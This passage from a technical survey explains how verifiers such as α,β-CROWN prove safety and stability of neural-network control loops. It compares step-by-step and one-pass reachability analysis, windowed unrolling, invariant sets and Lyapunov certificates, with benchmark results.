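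β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier, β. The controller's ReLU in the scalar loop gives a simple example. In the case x ≤ 0, its output p is zero, and with a lower slope of 0 in the dynamics network the upper bound is x′ ≤ x. Over the original box this is still 1, because the box includes positive values of x that don't belong to the case. But −βx is never negative when x ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

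x′ ≤ x − βx

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which is the exact maximum for this case. In larger networks, each split ReLU has its own multiplier, and the verifier improves the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps.

ReLU splitting is complete for piecewise-linear loops, because fixing every ReLU in a branch leaves a linear program, and the best multipliers give its exact optimum. Curved activations remain curved after any number of splits, so splitting never reduces them to a linear program. The GenBaB extension splits the input ranges of tanh and other nonlinear operations, which tightens the linear bounds on each piece.

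The number of inputs usually determines which kind of splitting works better. OVAL, another verifier in the competition that Bak and colleagues describe, split ReLUs in networks with many inputs and could switch to input splitting when there were few. Control loops usually have few inputs. The standard procedure in Li and colleagues' tutorial is to search for a counterexample by gradient descent, then try a single bounding pass, then split the input box. An unrolled network with new disturbances at every step has many more inputs, which favours splitting ReLUs.

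For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to an MILP solver, using the encoding described earlier with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN.

### Results on control benchmarks

In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first in both tracks of the latest yearly contest for network verifiers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck was a close second. It combines bound propagation with star sets, zonotopes and MILP, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

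The LSNC-ReLU benchmark is a single network with 6 inputs and 275 parameters. It combines a controller, a ReLU dynamics network trained to imitate a planar quadrotor, and a function that must decrease at every step if the loop is stable. A second benchmark, cersyve, combines the controller, dynamics and safety conditions of various control tasks into single ReLU networks with two to six state variables. Its queries cover the entire bounded state space, and half of its 12 properties are true. A third benchmark concerns nonlinear adaptive cruise control. The table shows how many properties each tool proved and refuted.

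| Tool | LSNC-ReLU (80 queries) | cersyve (12 queries) | Cruise control (50 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 proved, 12 refuted | 6 proved, 6 refuted | 34 proved, 16 refuted |
| Vibecheck | 68 proved, 12 refuted | 6 proved, 6 refuted | 32 proved, 17 refuted |
| PyRAT | 0 proved, 8 refuted | 5 proved, 6 refuted | 32 proved, 17 refuted |
| NNV | 0 proved, 9 refuted | 1 proved, 4 refuted | 18 proved, 1 refuted |

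The gap on LSNC-ReLU is striking for such a small network, but the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and trained its networks with the same kind of bounds that the verifier uses, which may favour tools that work similarly. The time limits were also short, averaging less than half a minute per query. On cersyve, which came from a different group, five of the tools that Ladner and colleagues ran proved at least five of the six true properties.

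The contest also shows how much splitting contributes. An entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN on the whole input box, without splitting. It found all six counterexamples on cersyve but proved none of the true properties. On the ACAS Xu networks it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 cruise control properties and Vibecheck refuted 17, so they must have disagreed on at least one. Neither lost any points, probably because of a new rule for borderline cases. Under this rule, a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

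Such cases arise because these tools compute with rounded numbers. α,β-CROWN uses ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding could in principle push a bound slightly past the true value. Of the twelve tools in the 2021 contest, Bak and colleagues list only ERAN as using arithmetic that accounts for all rounding errors up to the linear programming solver. This arithmetic made ERAN up to 64 times slower than it would be with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

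## Analysing the whole horizon at once or one step at a time

A safety proof needs bounds on the state at every step up to the limit T. A verifier can compute them one step at a time, or it can analyse the unrolled network directly.

Let P(X; g) be the set that a verifier returns, usually a box, when it bounds the outputs of a network g over all inputs in X. Step-by-step analysis applies P to the step network repeatedly and starts each time from the previous result:

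B₁ = P(X₀; g), B₂ = P(B₁; g), …, B_T = P(B_{T−1}; g)

One-pass analysis applies P to longer and longer unrolled networks and always starts from the initial set X₀:

A₁ = P(X₀; g), A₂ = P(X₀; g∘g), …, A_T = P(X₀; g∘…∘g)

where g∘g means g applied twice. Both are sound. A₁ and B₁ are the same set, and the difference begins at the second step. There the step-by-step analysis starts from every point of the box B₁, including points that the loop can't reach.

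### A rotating square

The scalar loop from the earlier sections can't show how much this matters. A continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so with one state variable the exact box contains nothing extra. With two state variables the loss can be large. Suppose that g rotates the state by 45 degrees:

x′ = (x − y)/√2

y′ = (x + y)/√2

If position and velocity are suitably scaled, the state of a frictionless pendulum making small swings rotates about the origin. Suppose it rotates by 45° at each step and the initial set is the square [−1, 1]². After one step the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width √2. The next step rotates this whole box, including the four corners outside the true set, and the box around the result has half-width 2. The half-width grows by a factor of √2 each step and reaches 16 after eight steps, although the true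 set has by then made one full turn and returned to the original square.

One-pass analysis multiplies the eight rotation matrices together, gets the identity matrix and returns [−1, 1]² exactly.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through the same calculation, known as Moore's rotation example, a classic of interval arithmetic. This re-boxing error is called the "wrapping effect" there, and it can occur even in stable systems. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies linear loops in which every state converges to a fixed point while the computed intervals diverge. If the map above also shrinks the state by 20% per step, the true square has a half-width of 0.17 after eight steps, but the box grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 per step and reaches a half-width of 2.7.

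### When one pass is never looser

Chen and colleagues proved that, for a large class of verifiers they call separable, the one-pass set always lies inside the step-by-step set. A separable verifier gives each operation in the network its own constraint on that operation's inputs and output, then finds the smallest and largest final states that satisfy all the constraints together. No other constraint may link neurons in different layers. MILP encodings, the triangle relaxation and CROWN's backward method are all separable. The proof also requires both analyses to use the same fixed shape for their results, such as a box.

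In one pass over two steps, the verifier covers every list of values for x₀, x₁, x₂ and the neurons between them that satisfies all the constraints. In any such list, the values up to x₁ satisfy the constraints of the first step, so x₁ lies in B₁. The values from x₁ onward therefore start in B₁ and satisfy the constraints of the second step, so the step-by-step analysis covers them too. This means the step-by-step analysis allows every x₂ that one pass allows. The converse fails because the step-by-step analysis also covers second steps that start in an empty corner of the box, which no first step reaches. For longer horizons, the argument repeats at each intermediate state.

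The proof assumes that each neuron has the same constraint in both analyses. In practice, the constraint depends on the neuron's pre-activation bounds, and a verifier that recomputes these bounds on the unrolled network usually gets narrower ones. The proof's conclusion still holds for an MILP, which encodes the ReLU exactly whatever the bounds are. It also holds for the triangle relaxation, because narrower bounds give a smaller triangle that lies inside the original.

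CROWN can break the assumption when it chooses new lower slopes for each range. Under the smallest-area rule, a ReLU whose input lies between −0.5 and 0.75 gets a lower slope of 1. If the range narrows to between −0.5 and 0.25, the slope becomes 0. At an input of 0.2, the lower bound on the output is therefore 0.2 with the wide range but 0 with the narrow one.

A loop with three state variables shows that the inclusion itself can fail:

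x′ = x

y′ = ReLU(x)

v′ = w − ReLU(w), with w = y − 0.5x − 0.25

The last line equals min(w, 0), so v is never positive after a step. Let x start between −1 and 0.5, and let y and v start at 0.

After one step, the step-by-step analysis bounds x between −1 and 0.5 and y between 0 and 0.5. Treating x and y as independent gives a range of −0.5 to 0.75 for w. The lower bound on ReLU(w) has slope 1, so ReLU(w) ≥ w, and the bound on v after two steps is 0, which is exact.

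Analysing the whole horizon in one pass keeps the relation y ≤ (x + 1)/3. This gives w ≤ 1/12 − x/6, so w lies between −0.5 and 0.25. These bounds are better, but they switch the slope of the lower bound on ReLU(w) to 0. The verifier then has only ReLU(w) ≥ 0, and the bound on v is 0.25.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover CROWN with slopes that adapt to the range, even though it covers CROWN with any fixed slopes and pre-activation bounds. The switch is also noticeable on trained networks, where *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) measured more discontinuities in CROWN than in other relaxations and attributes them to the adaptive lower line.

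Several repairs take little computation. Both sets contain all the reachable states, so a tool can run both analyses and keep the tighter limit for each variable. It can also take the pre-activation bounds for both analyses from the step-by-step run, which makes the constraints identical, so the theorem holds again. In the example, this sets the slope back to 1. α-CROWN would reach the same slope by optimising, since the limit on v is 0.25(1 − α), which falls to 0 as α rises to 1. The same problem affects input splitting, where a smaller box can get looser bounds than the box it came from. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) adds a step to its verifier to rule this out.

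### Where one pass does worse

Chen and colleagues first showed by example that analysing the whole horizon in one pass doesn't always give tighter bounds than going step by step. They trained a ReLU network to imitate a Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, and computed boxes with backward and forward linear bound propagation. One pass gave tighter boxes with the backward method, but with the forward method the step-by-step boxes were already tighter at the second step. Their theorem doesn't apply to the forward method because they could not find an optimisation problem with separate constraints that it solves.

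The scalar loop shows the reason. The table gives the range after two steps from [−1, 1], with every lower slope set to 1.

| Method | Range after two steps |
|---|---|
| Exact | [−1, 0.0625] |
| Forward propagation, step by step | [−1.11, 0.0625] |
| Forward propagation, one pass | [−1.46, 1.13] |

In one pass, x₁ enters the second step as a lower line and an upper line in x₀, so its repeated occurrences no longer cancel, just as those of s failed to cancel within a single step. Re-boxing replaces both lines with a single new input, x₁ itself, whose occurrences do cancel. In this loop, that gain outweighs anything lost by boxing, because a one-dimensional box is an interval and has no corners that could add unreachable states.

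### The price of one pass

Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off on a cart and pole. They trained one ReLU network, with four inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and four outputs, to imitate the whole closed loop under a conventional optimising controller. Each application of the network advances the system by 0.05 seconds. The cart started between 2.0 and 2.2 metres, moving at 1.0 to 1.2 metres per second, with the pole 0.104 to 0.174 radians to one side. They used the triangle relaxation for verification and solved the linear programs with Gurobi.

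The step-by-step boxes soon became too large to be useful, and the comparison shows them for only 8 steps. The one-pass boxes stayed informative for 30 steps, a horizon of 1.5 seconds. For the first 8 steps, the solver took 161.3 seconds in one pass and 3.1 seconds step by step.

That is a factor of 52. Analysing unrolled networks of one to eight steps from scratch involves 36 copies of the network instead of 8, which would explain only a factor of 4.5. Most of the extra time must come from the size of the individual linear programs. Chen and colleagues recommend treating the number of copies as a tuning parameter and making it as large as time and memory allow.

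The gap is sometimes smaller. When they tested a residual model using backward bound propagation instead of linear programs, analysing three steps in one pass took about twice as long as analysing them one at a time.

### Richer shapes

Re-boxing loses information because boxes fit the reachable states poorly. The verifier can also keep the step-by-step analysis and use a different shape. If it bounds x + y and x − y as well as x and y, the shape for two variables has eight sides. This removes the error completely in the rotation example, because the added bounds exactly describe a square standing on its corner.

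The fit is rarely so exact. A rotation of 22.5 degrees per step would enlarge a regular octagon by 8% each time, compared with 31% for a box. Chen and colleagues likewise found that going from four sides to eight narrowed the gap between step-by-step and one-pass analysis on their oscillator.

The number of sides becomes a problem in higher dimensions. Bounding every variable and the sum and difference of every pair takes 32 limits for a cart and pole and 288 for a system with twelve state variables. Each limit requires a separate optimisation. Chen and colleagues regard choosing good directions for large systems as an open problem.

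A tool can also let the shape turn with the set instead of adding sides. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* applies this to Moore's rotation, which it treats as a differential equation. Its algorithm covers the final set with many small boxes. When its internal computation tracked the set's orientation, 85 boxes were enough at every eighth of a turn. Without the orientation, the number needed rose over time, although the true set never grew.

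Neither remedy helps with curved sets. In an example from the same work, the line segment of points (ξ, 0), with ξ between −1 and 1, moves to the parabola (ξ, ξ²). Any convex shape that contains both ends of the parabola, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), also contains their midpoint (0, 1), which the system never reaches. A ReLU network can bend a set in much the same way.

Non-convex shapes can represent such sets, but they require binary variables. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients can take only two values. These give exact reachable sets for ReLU loops with memory, without unrolling. To keep the sets manageable, the user can cap the number of binary variables. The method then ranks all the unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangle relaxations to decide which to relax.

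### Windows of several steps

A verifier can also unroll a few steps at a time and restart from a new box only at the end of each window. With windows of k steps, it computes the box for step k directly from X₀, the box for step 2k from the box for step k, and so on. For the steps in between, it runs shorter queries from the start of the window.

Longer windows usually give tighter bounds, but not always. In the rotation example, a window of two steps is a quarter turn, which maps a box onto a box, so re-boxing adds no error. With windows of three steps, the verifier re-boxes after 135 and 270 degrees, when the square stands on its corner, and the half-width after eight steps is 2.

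Cai and colleagues used windows for controllers that take generated camera images as input. They distinguish two sources of error in their grid analysis. One-step error arises within a control period, when the analysis bounds the command separately from the state. Multi-step error arises between periods, when the analysis replaces the computed set with all the cells that the set touches.

In the taxiing example, composing the networks with the equations of motion reduced the one-step error of the earlier method, which bounds the steering command first. Appending the equations to the network as an extra layer failed at first, because α,β-CROWN's initial bounds on the steering angle passed 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues instead used exact star sets for the networks and a linear approximation with an error margin for the equations of motion.

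Unrolling reduces the multi-step error. From a single starting cell, the earlier method reached 55 cells after two control periods. Composition alone reduced this to 40, and a two-step window reduced it to 25. A second test started from all positions within 10 metres of the centreline and headings within 10 degrees, and ran each analysis until its set of cells stopped changing. The earlier method ended with 661 cells, composition with 383 and the two-step window with 240.

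On a grid with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step window could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. But on the original grid, the two-step window took 3,955 hours, summed over all machines, compared with 51 hours for composition alone.

Cai and colleagues' other example is a car that has to brake to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle. The grid has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. The controller is a convolutional network, which they tried at three rates.

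| Control rate | Cells unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, one step | Proved safe, two steps | Proved safe, three steps | Undecided after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 20 decisions per second, analysing one step at a time proved nothing, even for cars that were far away and almost stationary. In the slowest row of cells, a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per control period. The computed set still touches the next cell, and the next step starts from all of that cell. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance 60 centimetres per period, 40 times its real top speed in that row, until it hits the obstacle.

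Slower control helps the proof because the car moves further between re-boxings, but it makes the driving slightly worse, as the rising number of unsafe cells shows. It also changes the system, so a proof for a controller that acts five times per second does not apply to the same network acting 20 times per second. Longer windows leave the system unchanged, but three steps was the practical limit for this network. At 10 decisions per second, a three-step window took 374 hours of computing time, compared with 125 for one step.

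### Choosing where to re-box

A fixed window length can waste time in easy parts of the run and lose too much precision in hard ones. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) chooses the lengths automatically from a time budget. Its heuristic starts with one-pass queries from the initial set, for one step, then two, then three, and so on. After each query, it multiplies the number of steps in the whole horizon by the highest time per step so far. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, it stops lengthening the queries and covers the rest of the horizon in windows of about the length it has reached.

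The heuristic also evens out the windows, because a short last window would leave a loose final set. For a horizon of ten steps and a longest query of four, it uses windows of four, three and three steps instead of four, four and two. The longest queries come first because early errors have the most steps in which to grow.

Sidrane and Tumova used MILP queries to test the heuristic on four loops with small ReLU controllers and plants given by equations. They compared it with a schedule that the OVERT verifier's developers had tuned by hand. The table shows the results for the two car problems. The error is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by the total volume of boxes around a million simulated runs, so 1 would be nearly perfect.

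| Method | Car 1: error | Car 1: time | Car 2: error | Car 2: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 s | 37.9 | 11.1 s |
| Hand-tuned windows | 4.90 | 400 s | 5.29 | 378 s |
| TTT | 3.89 | 117 s | 4.43 | 131 s |

Across the four loops, TTT matched the hand-tuned error in 20% to 70% less time. It assumes that a query's time grows in proportion to its length, which underestimates the time MILP takes, so TTT can overrun its time budget. A larger budget also doesn't guarantee tighter sets.

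TTT tries to make every set tight, but a safety proof needs tight sets only near the unsafe states. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) presents an algorithm, CARV, that exploits this. CARV advances one step at a time until a box touches the unsafe set, then recomputes that box over a longer window. It searches the boxes it has already refined for a starting point. If none of them resolves the conflict, it goes back to the initial set and rebuilds the chain in windows of the maximum allowed length.

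In their main test, a robot drives past two round obstacles for 52 steps. The controller has hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 ReLUs. All the methods in the table use CROWN bounds.

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, from 648 pieces of the initial set | 540 s | Proved, using all 32 GB of memory |
| One pass | 390 s for 40 steps | Out of memory |
| Fixed windows of 10 steps | 9.7 s | Inconclusive |
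| CARV, windows of up to 10 steps | 9.3 s | Proved |

CARV re-boxed after every step up to step 35, where a box first touched an obstacle. Rober and How varied the window length from 6 to 24. Fixed windows succeeded only at a length of 8, while CARV succeeded at every length from 8 upwards. With windows of up to 24 steps, CARV could still prove safety when the radius of both obstacles was increased by 0.29. No box-based proof could tolerate an increase of more than 0.33. The fixed windows of 8 steps failed at an increase of 0.002.

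CLIPPER, the verifier that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, combines the two analyses on a single unrolled graph. It first runs a step-by-step pass to find the ranges over which it relaxes the plant's equations. If the resulting boxes are too loose for the proof, it uses these relaxations in a one-pass analysis to tighten those that fail.

CLIPPER can split the set of states at an intermediate step as well as splitting the initial box. It then repeats the step-by-step pass from each piece, because relaxations that are valid for one piece may not hold for another. With 96 pieces in each case, also splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial box.

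CLIPPER still reports its sets as boxes. On a benchmark with a steered vehicle, whose set of states rotates as the vehicle turns, it took 79 seconds, while CORA, which uses zonotopes, took 13. Akinwande and colleagues attribute the difference to the same wrapping that enlarges the rotating square.

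## Proofs for unlimited time from a single step

Unrolling more steps extends the time limit of a safety proof but doesn't remove it. A single copy of the step network g can cover all future steps if the verifier checks it over a suitable set of states.

### Invariant sets

A set S is invariant if g maps every state in S to a state in S. A loop that starts in S is still in S after one step, and by the same argument after every later step. If S contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the loop is safe for unlimited time.

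In the scalar loop from the earlier sections, [−1, 1] is invariant because g maps it onto [−1, 0.25]. Any bounds on the range that lie within [−1, 1] prove this, so the [−1, 1] that CROWN gives with both lower slopes fixed at 0 is enough. Analysing the controller separately gives [−1.5, 0.5], which extends below −1 and so doesn't prove invariance.

The initial set is often not invariant. For example, the scalar loop maps [0.8, 1] to [0.2, 0.25]. If only states above 1 are unsafe, S = [0, 1] proves safety. If the states from 0.4 to 0.6 are unsafe, the loop still skips them, but any single interval containing the initial states and their successors also contains the unsafe ones. S then needs two pieces, [0.8, 1] and [0, 0.25]. The step network maps the first piece into the second and the second into itself. For larger loops, a verifier can similarly unroll a few steps until every state has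 entered an invariant set.

### Growing an invariant set step by step

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) computes reachable sets one step at a time and stops when the newest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones. This may never happen, even if every set is exact. Starting from [0.8, 1], the scalar loop produces [0.2, 0.25], [0.05, 0.0625] and so on, and no two of these intervals overlap. Looser sets that keep only the upper limit solve the problem, because the first set is then x ≤ 1 and the second is x ≤ 0.25, which lies inside the first.

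The method therefore depends on a good template, the list of linear expressions to bound. In a cruise control example, boxes were so loose that the two cars appeared to collide. Octagons tracked the distance between the cars, but also their positions on the road, which grow forever. Bacci and colleagues designed a template by hand that bounds the distance between the cars but not their positions, which gave an invariant set.

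They computed the limits with an MILP that encodes the ReLU controller exactly. The controllers had two hidden layers of 64 neurons (32 for the bouncing ball), and equations described the plants. The same MILP could encode a ReLU dynamics network with further constraints. The table gives results with a time limit of 300 seconds per controller, averaged over the successful runs.

| Plant | Template | Controllers proved safe | Steps to an invariant set | Time |
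|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | Hand-designed | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor error | Hand-designed | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | Hand-designed | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | Hand-designed | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

With the shorter steps, the cart-and-pole analysis had to cover only 0.027 seconds of motion to prove that the pole never tips past 12 degrees. But Bacci and colleagues removed the limits on the cart's position, so the proof allows the cart to roll away indefinitely. The method's failures on the remaining controllers don't show that those controllers are unsafe, because it can also fail by running out of time or reporting a collision that never happens in the real loop.

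### Lyapunov functions on the joined graph

An invariant set keeps the state from leaving but doesn't make it approach a target. In the scalar loop, every negative state stays where it is forever. To prove that a loop settles at an equilibrium x*, a state that g maps to itself, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V. It assigns a number to each state, equals zero at x*, is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

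V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The scalar loop has no such function for x* = 0, because V(g(x)) = V(x) whenever x is negative. A second neuron in the controller fixes the loop:

π(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

The action is now −0.5x on both sides of zero, so g(x) is 0.25x for positive x and 0.5x for negative x. The function V(x) = |x| then falls by at least half at every step. V can be written as a small network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

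To check a candidate V, the verifier joins it to the loop. The state enters one copy of V directly. It also passes through π and f, and the predicted next state enters a second copy of V. The output is a single number,

F(x) = V(f(x, π(x))) − (1 − κ)V(x)

and the verifier has to prove that it is never positive. This graph contains f and π once and V twice, however long the loop runs.

The two copies of V have to be in the same graph. In the repaired scalar loop with κ = 0.5, V(x) ranges from 0 to 1 and V(g(x)) from 0 to 0.5. A verifier that used only these two ranges could prove only that F is at most 0.5, although the true maximum of F is 0.

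### The proof and its premise

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check F only over a bounded box B. Li and colleagues choose a level ρ and ask it to prove that every x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

V(x) ≥ ρ

F(x) ≤ 0 and g(x) ∈ B

Let S be the set of states in B where V is below ρ. A state x in S fails the first condition, so it satisfies the second. Its successor is therefore in B, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so the successor is also in S. This makes S invariant. Repeating the argument gives V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ·V(x(0)), which tends to zero. If V is continuous and zero only at x*, the state approaches x*.

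The requirement that g(x) stays in B is easy to overlook. For example, under the 45-degree rotation from the previous section with 20% shrinkage per step, V = x² + y² falls by 36% at every step from every state in the square [−1, 1]². But the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.13), outside the square, where the verifier has checked nothing and a learned model could behave in any way. The disc where V is below 1 fits inside the square, and no trajectory that starts in the disc leaves it.

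The first condition exempts states where V is high. Li and colleagues consider it too strict to require V to decrease throughout the box and then look for an invariant set inside, because this check is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

The argument also extends to disturbances. Li and colleagues let V(g(x)) exceed (1 − κ)V(x) by an amount that depends on the disturbance. If this amount is at most κρ, S remains invariant, although the state may no longer settle exactly at x*. For the cart and pole with four disturbances, this check needs eight inputs, compared with 16 for three unrolled steps.

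### Stabilising a learned quadrotor with integer programming

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used networks for the dynamics, the controller and V. They trained the dynamics network on simulations of a plant, then trained the controller and V together. All the networks used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Because leaky ReLUs are piecewise linear, an MILP can encode the whole check exactly. The solver finds the state that most violates a condition, and training uses that state to correct the controller and V.

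The neighbourhood of the equilibrium x* needed special care because F is exactly zero at x*, so there is no margin for error. A trained dynamics network usually predicts a slight drift even when the drone hovers perfectly. Dai and colleagues subtract this drift as a constant, so that x* is an exact equilibrium of the model.

V has a similar problem. Close to x*, a ReLU network is usually a single linear function, and a linear function that is zero at x* is negative on one side of it unless the function is zero everywhere. V therefore includes an added term |R(x − x*)|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*). The matrix R has full column rank, so this term is positive everywhere except at x*. The solver checks that V(x) is at least a fixed fraction of this term, instead of checking the strict inequality V(x) > 0.

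Rounding also requires a tolerance. Dai and colleagues accept violations of about 10⁻⁶, and a code example by Li and colleagues allows the same amount. With a violation of τ at each step, V is guaranteed to fall only to about τ/κ, which is 10⁻⁵ for τ = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.1. The proof then shows that the state reaches a tiny region around x* and stays there, but not that it converges to x*.

The table shows the networks and the average time for training and verification together. One training method added the solver's counterexamples to a training set, and the other used gradient descent to reduce the worst violation directly.

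| Plant | State variables | Hidden neurons in f | Hidden neurons in π | Hidden neurons in V | Counterexample training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 20 | 24 | 36 | Timed out after 5 days | 65.7 h |

These times are for small regions around the equilibrium. Larger regions took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. The networks are tiny. The largest check has 116 hidden neurons, counting V twice, plus a few for clipping and absolute values. A more accurate model of the 3D quadrotor would have needed a network too large for the solver. In simulations with the original equations, V sometimes rose, but the quadrotor always reached its target.

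Dai and colleagues set ρ to the smallest value of V on the boundary of the box, which leaves a gap. A continuous motion can't leave the box without crossing the boundary, but the state of a discrete-time loop can jump over it. If V is also low somewhere outside the box, the state could land there without violating the decrease condition. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this by minimising V over all states outside the checked region, within a larger domain that has to contain every successor.

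### Faster checks and simpler candidates

Later work reduced the role of the MILP solver. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) combines MILP verification with approximate, gradient-based checks that need less computation during training. Bound propagation can replace the solver, as α,β-CROWN's results on the LSNC-ReLU quadrotor benchmark show. The benchmark's time limits cover only verification, while the times of Dai and colleagues include training, so the two aren't directly comparable.

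Restricting the form of V can guarantee that the search ends. Chen and colleagues try functions of the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. Their learner proposes a P that works on all the sampled states, and an optimiser with integer variables either confirms it or returns a state where V fails to decrease. The learner chooses each P near the middle of the remaining candidates, so every counterexample rules out a large share of them. If the set of valid matrices contains even a small ball, the search finds a valid P in a finite number of rounds.

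Such simple functions may not fit a complicated loop. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets V depend on the next few states as well as the current one. With one extra state, V is a quadratic function of x and g(x) together, so it can have a different shape in each linear region of the step network without separate parameters for each. The check then requires more copies of g, but their number depends on the chosen form of V, not on how long the loop runs.

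### Safe actions without a controller network

This approach can't stabilise some plants. Dai and colleagues note that it fails for a unicycle, which needs a less regular controller than a ReLU network can provide. But a vehicle doesn't have to settle at a target to stay safe forever.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, demonstrate this on a learned model of a unicycle-like vehicle with four state variables. An MILP that contains the dynamics network chooses the action at every step. It brings the next state as close as possible to a reference path, subject to

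φ(x(t+1)) ≤ max(0, φ(x(t)) − γ·Δt)

Here φ is a safety index that is zero or negative at safe states, Δt is the step length, and γ is the minimum rate at which an unsafe state must recover.

A safety index based only on the distance to an obstacle fails because a car can be far away and still moving too fast to stop in time. Wei and Liu add a term for how quickly the distance changes and tune the parameters with an evolutionary algorithm. They aim for every state to have at least one allowed action. Proving this is harder than proving a property of a fixed controller, because the verifier has to find a suitable action for each state instead of evaluating a given one.

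They tested the index on 40,000 sampled states and found an allowed action for every one. They also proved that samples can guarantee the property everywhere if the samples are dense enough and satisfy the constraint with a margin proportional to their spacing. But in four dimensions, 40,000 points is only about 14 per axis, so this test alone is much weaker than a proof. The number of samples the theorem needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

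In 100 simulated collision-avoidance tasks, the tuned index succeeded in all 100, a hand-designed one in 89, and distance alone in none. Choosing an action took 0.36 seconds on average with 100 ReLUs in the dynamics network and 0.84 seconds with 200. Wei and Liu stopped the solver at 2 seconds, which they considered the limit for real-time control, and a four-layer network with 100 neurons per layer exceeded it. The follow-up, *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024), over-approximates the dynamics network and tunes the index for the worst next state that the approximation allows.

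### Why no algorithm settles every loop

Verifying a ReLU loop over a fixed number of steps is hard but always possible in principle. No algorithm can settle every case when the number of steps is unlimited. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by building a loop that runs a computer program.

The program uses two counters and three kinds of instructions: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is zero, and jump to another line if a counter is zero. Programs like this can perform any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one ever stops. The state of the loop consists of the two counters and the current line number, and each step executes one instruction. ReLUs are well suited to this. For a counter c, ReLU(c − 1) subtracts 1 and stops at zero. For a line number p, the expression

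ReLU(p − n + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − n) + ReLU(p − n − 1)

equals 1 if p = n and 0 for every other whole number, so it can switch on the instruction on line n. The loop reaches the line number of the final "stop" instruction exactly when the program stops.

This network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and its output becomes the plant's next state. The dynamics network could equally compute the next state by itself, with a controller that does nothing. The loop starts from a single state, so large initial sets don't cause the difficulty.

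Certificates can still succeed because checking a given S or V covers only a fixed number of steps. For a piecewise-linear loop and a set S made of finitely many polyhedra, an exact solver can always decide whether S passes. The theorem rules out a method that works for every loop, but many individual loops have simple certificates.

It also implies that some safe loops have no such polyhedral certificate, at least with rational coefficients. Otherwise, one program could unroll the loop for more and more steps, looking for an unsafe trajectory, while another tried every possible S in turn. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether any given loop is safe.

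### When a certificate is worth finding

A finite-horizon proof needs only the model, the initial states and the unsafe states. A certificate also requires finding S or V, and the check has to cover all of S, which can be much larger than the initial set. For the 3D quadrotor, the search took almost three days even with very small networks.

The two methods also differ in what a counterexample shows. An exact analysis of the unrolled network gives a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state, whereas a counterexample to V is only a state where V doesn't fall fast enough. The loop may still be safe from that state, and another V might prove it.

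For a drone that crosses a field of obstacles in 50 steps, a 50-step proof covers the whole task, so a certificate adds little. A cruise controller or a hovering drone has no natural last step. Once a certificate is found for such a system, its proof covers any length of time, while unrolling just one hour at 0.1-second steps would take 36,000 copies of the step network.

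## What a piecewise-linear loop gains over a plant given by equations

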